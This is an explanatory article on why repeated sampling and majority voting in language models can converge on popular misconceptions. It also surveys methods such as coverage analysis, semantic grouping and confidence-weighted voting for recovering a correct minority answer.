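# Recovering truthful answers from many model samples when the majority is confidently wrong

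## How repeated sampling can agree on a false answer

A language model picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so asking it the same question several times usually produces different answers. Engineers use this variation to improve accuracy by collecting many answers and keeping the most common one, since they expect the correct answer to recur more consistently than any particular mistake. In the best-known version, self-consistency, each answer comes from a separately sampled chain of reasoning. The method fails when a model leans towards one particular mistake, as it may with a popular misconception, and researchers have since looked for ways to identify a correct answer that most of the samples contradict.

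Many people believe that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis, but the evidence doesn't support this. In a hypothetical example, a model is asked "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" 20 times. It answers arthritis 14 times, correctly answers that there is no particular harm four times, and predicts brittle bones once and longer fingers once. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built from questions that invite misconceptions, recorded the arthritis answer from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Newer models may well get this question right.

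Each of the 20 answers is a sample, meaning one answer drawn at random from the model's output distribution for the question, and together they form a pool. Arthritis, with 70% of the votes, is the majority answer, which here means the most common answer even when its share is below half. A selection rule is any procedure that picks one answer from the pool. The simplest is majority voting, which returns the myth here even though four of the 20 samples are correct.

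### Why samples vary

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, enters at this point, in a formula that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives as:

P(token v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text. An early draw can determine the content of the whole answer. For example, an answer that begins "Nothing" is likely to go on to describe a harmless outcome, while one that begins "You may develop" is likely to name a disease.

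A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. Higher values make the probabilities more equal, and lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the top-scoring token. With outside sources of randomness removed, the model is then deterministic, as Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, so twenty samples would all give the same answer.

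In the simple case where the whole answer depends on one token, raising the temperature cannot make a minority answer the most likely one. Suppose that at temperature 1 the myth has probability 0.70, the correct answer 0.20 and a third answer 0.10. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which keeps the answers in the same order.

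| Temperature | Myth | Correct answer | Stray answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

The correct answer turns up four times as often at temperature 2 as at 0.5, but it never becomes the most common answer, because temperature divides every score by the same positive number and so cannot change their order. The order can change for answers that run over many tokens, since the probability of a whole answer combines many draws. In practice, temperature still mostly affects how often a minority answer appears and seldom makes it the majority. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of question-model pairs.

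### Why a model can favour a common falsehood

The myth leads because of how the model was trained. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust a model so that it assigns high probability to text that people have written. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this stage as estimating the distribution of text. Training lowers the average of −log p(x), where x is a piece of training text and p(x) is the probability that the model gives it.

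A small calculation shows what follows for the knuckles. Say that 70% of the relevant passages in the training text name arthritis and 30% do not, and that the model gives arthritis probability q. The average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

and it is lowest at q = 0.7. A model that fitted this text perfectly would, at temperature 1, produce the myth in 14 samples out of 20 on average. Nothing in the formula refers to joints.

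Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrast it with arithmetic errors, such as GPT-3 answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. That error comes from a poor grasp of the patterns in the training text, so a model that fits the text better should make it less often. But a better fit can make a model more likely to repeat the knuckle myth. *Truthful AI* (2021) likewise attributes GPT-3's repetition of common false statements to its being good at its training objective. Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

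Real training text is messier than a 70–30 split because most myths also have pages that debunk them. Truth might have some advantage of its own when a model is trained on both. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of this idea by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied the frequencies would split its probability evenly between the correct solution and the wrong ones.

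When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, counted against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, which is no preference. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. One exception was a false rule of a different construction, over which the correct solution did have an advantage, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. The experiment used tiny models and artificial mathematics, so it cannot show what happens with questions about knuckles. But a popular misconception resembles the consistent rule much more than the random errors, because thousands of people make the same mistake in the same words.

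Repetition can also make a false answer far more common than it is in the made-up pool. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on documents with planted false claims. In their heaviest reported condition, the models gave the planted answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time.

More training does not reliably fix this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested published intermediate versions of the model OLMo3. Each version saw correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then had to label a new claim such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true. As training went on, the labels switched back and forth between matching what is true and matching what merely sounds true. Wen and colleagues suspect that the computations behind these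 two behaviors compete for capacity in the model, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails.

After pre-training, developers train a model further to make it more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that this post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It therefore leaves fewer questions like the one about knuckles, but a model's samples may still agree on the misconceptions that remain.

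### Random and systematic error

Repeated samples don't always agree on a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The errors vary because the model favors no particular wrong date, and anyone comparing the samples can take that disagreement as a warning.

Voting handles scattered errors of this kind well, provided that the truth comes up at least slightly more often than any single mistake. If a second pool of 20 has four correct samples, as in the knuckles example, and 16 that each give a different wrong answer, the correct answer wins with four votes to one for each of the others. Only the spread of the wrong votes differs from the first pool.

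When a model's error is systematic, drawing more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.2 and repeats the myth with probability 0.7. The correct answer then outnumbers the myth in about 1 in 300 pools of 20 samples, and in fewer than 1 in ten million pools of 100. As the pool grows, the vote shares approach the model's own output probabilities, so the majority settles on the model's most likely answer, which here is the myth. The vote becomes more stable because it estimates those probabilities more precisely, and this stability is not evidence that the answer is true.

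Voting cancels out mistakes only if the voters' errors are at most weakly correlated, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain. Correlated errors coincide more than chance would predict, falling on the same questions and often on the same wrong answer. A program may draw each sample from a model independently, with no influence from the last. But all the samples come from the same distribution and share its biases, so when one gets a question wrong, the others tend to as well. Pooling several models helps only to the extent that their biases differ, and models trained on much the same text may have the same biases.

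### Two conditions for recovering the correct answer

Anyone who hopes to do better than the majority on such questions needs two things. The first is a correct answer somewhere in the pool. If a single sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of K samples is right follows from the formula that Orly and colleagues use for repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^K

For the knuckle question, with p = 0.2 and K = 20, the chance that at least one sample is correct is about 99%. With p = 0.01 it falls to 18%, so about four pools in five would contain no correct answer for a selection rule to pick. The extreme case is the self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives in every, or nearly every, sample. No selection rule can recover the correct answer from a pool that contains only the myth, so recovering it requires other samples, perhaps from another model.

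The second condition is a signal other than frequency that favours the correct answer, because vote counts alone can't distinguish a correct majority from a false one. Suppose that on another question 14 samples are right, four repeat a myth and two are strays, the same split as on the knuckle question. A rule that uses only counts must treat the two pools alike, so it can't get both questions right. Majorities are often right, so always rejecting them will usually lose more correct answers than it gains. The extra signal must differ between the two pools in a way that favours the correct answer in each.

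Three signals recur in the research. The first is the vote count, which records how often each answer appears and remains the baseline for other rules to beat. The second is the model's own prediction of how popular each answer will be, which can be compared with the vote count to find answers that are more common than predicted. The third is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A small classifier called a probe can learn to estimate from these activations whether an answer is correct. Probes have some appeal here because, as Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a model may encode the correct answer internally and still keep generating a wrong one.

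### What each signal requires from the model

The signals require different levels of access to the model. Counting votes requires only the text of the answers. Using predicted vote shares also requires only text if the model writes out its prediction, for example as a percentage.

Some other scores need token probabilities, which the softmax produces before the program draws a token. One example is P(True), the probability that a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. A user without token probabilities can estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the replies, but this takes many more calls. Token probabilities can also provide a predicted vote share without the model stating a percentage, if the user asks which answer most others would choose and uses the probability of each option as its predicted share.

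Probes need the most access because they read activations, which exist only inside the running model. A researcher must therefore have the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) or work for a company that does. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them all three kinds of access.

Developers can have far fewer options with leading closed models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning mode is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn that mode off. Similarly, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that no longer affect Anthropic's model. A developer using GPT-6 Astra can still ask a question 20 times, but has to accept whatever variation OpenAI's settings allow and can choose among the answers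 only by their text.

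## Collecting samples and checking for the correct answer among them

Building a pool takes four steps:

1. Ask the question K times in separate conversations, so that no answer can influence the next.
2. Cut each response down to its final answer. Orgad and colleagues had a language model do this.
3. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
4. Count the answers in each group, keeping refusals separate.

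The right K depends on what the pool is for. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used eight responses per question to measure how many facts a model knows, and at that size the overall figure was stable to within half a percentage point. Eight is too few to find rare answers reliably. An answer with a probability of 3% turns up in about 22% of pools of eight and 60% of pools of 30. A 95% chance of catching an answer with probability p requires K to be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p), which is 14 samples for p = 20%, 59 for p = 5% and 299 for p = 1%.

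A temperature of 1 is a reasonable place to start. Orgad and colleagues used it and found that lower temperatures generally produced less truthful answers over repeated trials.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The easiest way to group answers is to compare their text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This works for dates and numbers, but it treats "arthritis" and "joint inflammation" as different answers.

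A common alternative is mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "You get arthritis in your fingers" entails "you get arthritis", but not the reverse, so a strict test puts them in separate groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A classifier compares two answers in both directions and labels each direction as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. The classifier can be a small model trained for this task, or a general language model that sees the question and both answers.

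McCabe and colleagues also compared the groupings with a human annotator's, using 100 responses from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions. Where the annotator saw several meanings, both kinds of classifier agreed with the annotator on about 85% of pairs of responses. Where the annotator saw only one meaning, the small classifier agreed on 89% of pairs and the language model on 80%, so the language model wrongly separated a fifth of them.

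Mistakes like these can change which answer wins. Suppose the 14 arthritis answers in the knuckles pool came in five wordings, each used at most three times. Plain text matching would count each wording as a separate answer, so four identical "no particular harm" answers would win. That answer is correct, but the same mistake could make a myth win on a question that the model usually gets right.

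Wrongly merging different answers has the opposite effect. If a pool has eight votes for no harm, seven for arthritis and five for brittle bones, the correct answer, no harm, leads. But a classifier that merges the two ailments creates a false majority of 12.

*Anchor and Check* (2026) compared text matching with entailment for grouping answers to two sets of short factual questions. In an audit of 200 answer pairs that the entailment classifier had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Entailment also made agreement between answers a slightly worse guide to correctness, lowering AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.) So entailment isn't necessarily better for short answers, and it is worth reading the top two groups when they are close.

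### Five kinds of pool

Orgad and colleagues drew 30 samples per question at temperature 1 and sorted the resulting pools by how often the correct answer and the most common wrong answer appeared. They mostly discuss TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The example pools below come from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, except for the one marked as hypothetical.

| Type | Threshold (of 30 samples) | Example pool | Could a selection rule repair it? |
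|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | Correct answer at least 15 times | "Collar" 30 | Nothing to repair |
| Consistently incorrect, correct answer present | Same wrong answer at least 15 times, correct answer at least once | "Caerleon" 29, "Blaenavon" 1 | Yes |
| Consistently incorrect, correct answer absent | Same wrong answer at least 15 times, correct answer never | "Caerleon" 30 (hypothetical) | No |
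| Two competing answers | One correct and one wrong answer, each at least 5 times and no more than 5 apart | "Q" 15, "X" 15 | Yes |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | "Barry Lancet" 4, "Frederick Forsyth" 1, 20 other names | Only if the correct answer appears |

The Caerleon question asks which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, and the answer is Blaenavon. The pool of Q and X answers is for the question of which letter is missing from the names of all 50 American states. The answer is Q, since Texas has an X. Frederick Forsyth wrote *The Kill List*, the novel in the last example. Orgad and colleagues also define a type for questions that the model refuses to answer at least half the time. Together the types cover 96% of this model's errors on TriviaQA.

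The types overlap by design. The Q and X pool, with 15 votes for each answer, meets the thresholds for consistently correct, consistently incorrect and two competing answers.

Chance also affects which type a question falls into. If the model's true probability of answering Blaenavon is one in 30, a fresh pool of 30 samples would miss it about 36% of the time, leaving no correct answer for a rule to select. Sometimes the correct answer is more common. Asked which French Canadian became Canada's prime minister in 1968, the model answered Jean Chrétien 21 times and Pierre Trudeau, the correct answer, four times. A probe picked the correct answer in both this pool and the original Blaenavon pool.

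The risk of overruling the majority differs between the types of pool. In the consistently incorrect pools the majority is always wrong, so overruling it can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the majority was right in 50% of the pools with two competing answers and in 38% of the many-answer pools that contained the correct answer.

### How coverage grows

Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct sample in the pool. It is the highest accuracy any selection rule could reach with those pools.

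If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Coverage for a set of questions is the average of this chance across the questions. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an example in which a model always answers half the questions correctly and never answers the other half correctly. Coverage with two samples is 50%, but putting the average accuracy of 0.5 into the formula would give 75%.

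The same effect makes coverage grow slowly. The first few samples cover the easy questions, leaving mostly those the model rarely gets right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, model the questions' success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The uncovered share then falls roughly as K^(−α), where α is small if many questions have success rates near zero. Halving the uncovered share takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or four times as many when α is 0.5 and 16 times when it is 0.25. If the model never gets some questions right, coverage levels off below 100%.

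Coverage can be much higher than vote accuracy. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for each of 500 competition maths problems. Coverage reached 88%, but the most common answer was correct on only 45% of the problems, and that figure had nearly stopped rising by 64 samples. With 10,000 samples per problem on grade-school maths, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage and 87% vote accuracy.

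Some of that coverage may be luck, since the answers to school problems are often small whole numbers. Luck matters even more in multiple choice. Ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time, so high coverage on such questions is almost no evidence of what a model knows.

On the open questions in TriviaQA, coverage for Mistral-7B-Instruct levelled off at around 30 samples. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) used ambiguous database questions and counted how many of the valid readings each pool of samples contained. Its coverage was still rising between 100 and 200 samples.

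### Widening the pool

When the correct answer is missing from the samples, raising the temperature is the easiest thing to try. Orly and colleagues measured its effect on the success rate for coding, maths and multiple-choice reasoning questions, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the answer at temperature 0 was right, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If it was wrong, the success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell. Questions that the model answers with a misconception at temperature 0 belong to the second group, if the model can produce the correct answer at all.

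Suppose, as a simplified case, that the whole answer depends on one token, with the myth at 99% and the truth at 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lifts the truth to about 4.5%, and the chance of finding it among 20 samples rises from 18% to 60%. The myth still easily wins a majority vote. For the knuckle question, 20 samples at temperature 1 already include the correct answer almost every time, so raising the temperature can add little coverage.

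Measured gains are mostly smaller. On the ambiguous database questions, coverage rose from 38.4% at temperature 1 to a peak of 41.8% at 1.3. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), coverage on coding problems rose up to a temperature of 2.6, then fell as the model began to produce invalid text. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that samples disagreed far more at a temperature of 3, but only because the high temperature ruined them.

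Mixing several temperatures adds little. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture and found that it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some pool sizes. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each pool size. Larger pools often favor higher temperatures, but *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) shows that this is guaranteed only under certain conditions, chiefly that the hardest questions gain proportionally the most from extra randomness. If they don't, larger pools can favor lower temperatures.

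More varied text doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) replaced random sampling with a systematic search through likely continuations, which generally did better than sampling even though its outputs were less varied in wording.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning. On questions that Mistral-7B seemed able to answer, judging by its token probabilities, it gave the same answer 99% of the time with stray spaces added and 97% with typos, but only 66% with the options shuffled.

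Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked for the same facts in two phrasings, with 16 samples each, and the top answer's share differed between phrasings by 16 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is noise, since two pools of 16 from identical wording would differ by about 13 points on average if the true share were 70%. Neither experiment measured whether rewording produced correct answers that were absent from the original question's samples, so it remains unclear whether rewording improves coverage.

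Asking for several different candidates produces the largest gains in coverage, the share of cases where the correct answer is among the candidates. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tested verbalized sampling, a prompt that requests several answers with a probability for each, for predicting a particular person's opinion. With Gemini Flash, coverage rose to 73.2%, more than twice that of asking directly. But using the model's own probabilities to choose among the candidates gave the right answer in only 34.8% of the covered cases, compared with 25% for choosing at random among four. Final accuracy was lower than with direct questions.

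The exact prompt may not matter much. On questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well as verbalized sampling.

Another option is to list the answers already collected and forbid the model to repeat them. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) did this to find faults in scientific papers. Independent sampling found 80 of 178 known issues. Forbidding repeats raised that to 140 but used about five times as many tokens.

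Forbidding "arthritis" would likewise push a model towards other answers about knuckles, including the correct one. But the instructions then make each answer appear about once, so its count no longer reflects how likely the model was to give it. Anyone using vote counts should therefore keep the independent samples separate and use the prompted candidates only to extend the list of possible answers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns code, maths, opinions or questions with many valid answers. These methods are still mostly untested for recovering the truth about popular misconceptions.

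### Reading a pool without labels

Assigning Orgad's types requires the correct answer, which practitioners usually don't know. Without it, they can still see whether the votes are concentrated, split or scattered.

Scattered votes are a warning, as with the birthday question. Any pool also gives an estimate of how much the model has left to say. McCabe and colleagues borrow a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see from the number they have seen exactly once. The chance that the next sample brings a new meaning is roughly

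(number of answers that appear once) / (number of samples)

For the knuckles pool this is 2/20, or 10%. For the Forsyth pool it is about two-thirds, so more samples would keep producing new names. It is only 3% for the Caerleon pool, where the model is almost always wrong. A practitioner can use the estimate to decide when to stop sampling, but a new meaning may be another mistake.

Large majorities are right more often than small ones. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found that an answer's vote share predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.825. Misconceptions are among the exceptions, and a count of thirty votes does not show whether an answer such as "collar" or "Caerleon" is a misconception or correct.

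Matta and colleagues point out that vote shares estimate how often a model produces an answer, and that reading them as degrees of belief takes a further assumption. A 97% share therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model is 97% sure. They tested this assumption with two-step questions. Giving the model the answer to the first step makes the question easier, so its confidence should not fall, yet the top answer's share fell on 31% of questions. They took 16 samples per question, so noise must account for some of these drops.

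Other ways of checking whether a model knows an answer are also inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues compared six, including asking the model for a confidence score and adding "none of the above" to the options. For Mistral-7B, these two checks gave the same result on 54% of questions in a broad academic test, but on only 7% in a test of everyday common sense.

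## Majority voting and confidence-weighted voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted the model with a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled many responses at a temperature above 0, kept only the final answers and returned the most common one.

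Before this, the usual practice was to take one response at temperature 0. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than wrong ones. Taking the majority answer from 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose less on two tests of everyday knowledge, from 79.0% to 80.7% on one and from 75.3% to 81.6% on the other.

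The maths benchmark GSM8K is now easy for language models. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports that a maths model with 7 billion parameters answers 93.5% of GSM8K problems correctly in a single attempt. Voting still helps on harder problems, such as those in the AIME, an American high-school maths competition. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal et al., 2025) reports that taking the majority answer from eight samples raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 50.9% to 67.9% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 35.7% to 45.9% on the 2025 problems.

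Self-consistency is also still taught as a standard method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it and says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples. For any given question, this is true only if the model's most likely answer is correct.

### Why the vote settles on the likeliest answer

Suppose each sample gives the correct answer with probability p₁ and a misconception with probability p₂. Score a sample +1 if correct, −1 if it repeats the misconception and 0 otherwise, and let D be the total score over K samples. The correct answer can win the vote only if D is at least zero.

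Each sample adds p₁ − p₂ to D on average, so by the law of large numbers, D/K approaches p₁ − p₂ as the pool grows. If the misconception is more likely, D eventually becomes negative and the correct answer loses. If the correct answer is more likely than every wrong one, it eventually wins by the same argument. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most likely answer.

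Nguyen and colleagues prove how fast this happens. For any positive t, the quantity e^(tD) is at least 1 whenever D is at least 0, so the probability that D ≥ 0 can't exceed the average value of e^(tD). The samples are independent, which turns that average into a product of K equal factors:

P(D ≥ 0) ≤ (p₁e^t + p₂e^(−t) + 1 − p₁ − p₂)^K

The right-hand side is smallest when e^(2t) = p₂/p₁, and the bracket then equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)². Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), it follows that

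P(the vote is correct) ≤ exp(−K(√p₁ − √p₂)²)

When the correct answer is the most likely one, the same expression is an upper bound on the probability that a given wrong answer gets at least as many votes. The vote is therefore correct with probability at least 1 minus the sum of these bounds over all wrong answers.

For example, if p₁ = 0.35, p₂ = 0.55, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over other answers, the exponent is about 0.0225 per sample. The table compares the bound with the actual chance of a correct vote when ties are broken at random.

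| Samples | Chance that the vote is correct | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 98% |
| 25 | 14% | 57% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 400 | about 0.001% | 0.012% |

The bound is loose for small pools, but it shows the rate of decline, with every additional 100 samples cutting the bound by a factor of about ten.

The square roots matter because, for the same gap, a vote settles in fewer samples when both answers are less likely. If the two leading answers had probabilities of 25% and 5%, the gap would still be 20 points, but the exponent would be 0.076, more than three times as large. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a simpler bound that uses only the gap, so it is the same in both cases.

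In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) show that further sampling rarely changes an established majority. They gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models and took each model's majority answer from 16 responses per question. They then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the new responses agreed on a different one. Requiring five or six to agree changed few answers, and requiring seven or eight changed none.

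### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Real question sets usually include some questions where voting helps and some where it hurts. Suppose 60% are easy questions, on which a sample is correct with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The other 40% are misconception questions like the example above. A single sample is right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 62% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the vote gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every misconception question wrong, so its accuracy approaches 60%. With a moderate number of samples, its accuracy is above 62%.

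| Samples | Easy questions | Misconception questions | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 62.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 28.5% | 69.4% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 14.3% | 65.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| 400 | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The vote settles about nine times as fast on the easy questions, because their exponent is 0.2 per sample rather than 0.0225. Most of the gains therefore come from the first few samples, after which adding more mostly causes losses. Stopping at seven samples gives the best total, but the vote still does worse on the misconception questions than a single sample would.

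Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) described this pattern in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They considered questions with two possible answers, where a share α are easy, with probability e of a correct sample, and the rest are hard, with probability h. Going from K to K + 2 samples, for odd K, changes overall accuracy in proportion to

α(2e − 1)[e(1 − e)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2h)[h(1 − h)]^M, where M = (K + 1)/2

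The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as M grows, but the one whose probability is closer to one half shrinks more slowly, which in the mixed set is the loss. (The theorem's printed condition on α is reversed, but this formula from its proof is correct.) The paper's formula for the best number of samples also gives seven here if we leave out the stray answers and set h to 0.35/0.90.

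The opposite pattern, in which overall accuracy falls at first and then rises, is also possible. Chen and colleagues found it in simulated questions with e = 0.65 and h = 0.1. Accuracy on the hard questions started so low that it soon had little further to fall, while accuracy on the easy ones kept improving slowly.

They also found a rise and fall with a real model, GPT-3.5, as the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000 on 500 claims from the fact-checking test AVeriTeC. On one claim, the model chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time, almost the same as in the example above.

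Average accuracy can hide these losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the Llama model's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. A few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points, which outweighed many smaller losses.

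*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general limit for votes between a right and a wrong answer. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the probability that whatever the voters share leaves each of them less than 50% likely to be right. In the mixed set the voters share the question, so the error rate approaches 40%. The same work calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. If γ is the correlation between voters, n of them are worth

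n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. In the mixed set, γ is about 0.21, so even 400 samples are worth fewer than five independent voters.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

Plain voting treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. A weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer instead. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) give sample i, with confidence score c_i, the weight

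w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T)

and return the answer with the largest total weight. This T is separate from the sampling temperature. A large T makes the weights nearly equal, which gives a plain vote. A very small T gives almost all the weight to the single most confident sample. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model and type of score using 10% of their questions, so the method needs some questions with known answers.

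They compared three kinds of confidence score, each with its own assumption about what a model can reveal:

- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100. Weighting by it assumes that the model gives higher numbers to its correct answers than to its wrong answers to the same question.
- **Response probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. This assumes that the model writes correct responses with more predictable wording.
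- **P(True)** comes from asking the model to check its own response. This assumes that the model can recognize an error it has just made.

P(True) adds little compute because the program only appends a prompt of about 20 tokens to each finished response and reads the probability of the next token.

Response probability is a poor weight for short factual answers. A model samples a short answer in proportion to its probability, so weighting votes by that probability counts it twice. In the example, the misconception scores 0.55² and the correct answer 0.35², which increases the ratio between them from about 1.6 to about 2.5.

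In long responses, the weights often barely differ. Wang and colleagues tried weighting votes by response probability in their original experiments, and PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with the weighted vote and 74.4% with the plain vote. The model gave nearly the same probability to every response.

### When a confident minority can win

In a large pool, a weighted vote selects the answer with the highest product of probability p and average weight μ. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for normally distributed scores. In the example, the correct answer needs an average weight more than 0.55/0.35 = 1.57 times that of the misconception. In the earlier knuckles pool, with 14 votes for arthritis and four for the correct answer, this ratio must be more than 3.5.

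Raw confidence scores often can't differ by that much. With the example's probabilities, if the misconception's average stated confidence is above 64%, the correct answer loses even if its own average is 100%. A small T in the formula magnifies the differences. With T = 0.1 and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the correct answer would win with a confidence of 95% against 90% for the misconception. But a wrong minority with the same five-point advantage could then overturn a correct majority.

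So the scores must distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that common tests of confidence don't check this. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and reports 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches its accuracy, but all answers to the same question get equal weight, so weighting can't change the result of the vote.

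Choosing the single most confident sample usually does worse than voting. With ten samples, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 4.5% relative to a plain vote, even with P(True), their best score. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains that, with such scores, a rule that picks one response can't cancel out errors, and a larger pool gives it more chances to pick an outlier. Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically that, with normally distributed scores and enough samples, the answer whose scores vary most will be chosen, even if its average score is lower.

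Votes can also be weighted by how stable each answer is. The method in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a chain of reasoning partway through, has the model complete it again and gives weight to answers that recur. It can provably recover a correct minority answer, mainly on the condition that correct answers recur more reliably than wrong ones. That may be reasonable to assume when the errors are arithmetic slips, but a model may repeat a familiar misconception very reliably.

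### Results on reasoning problems

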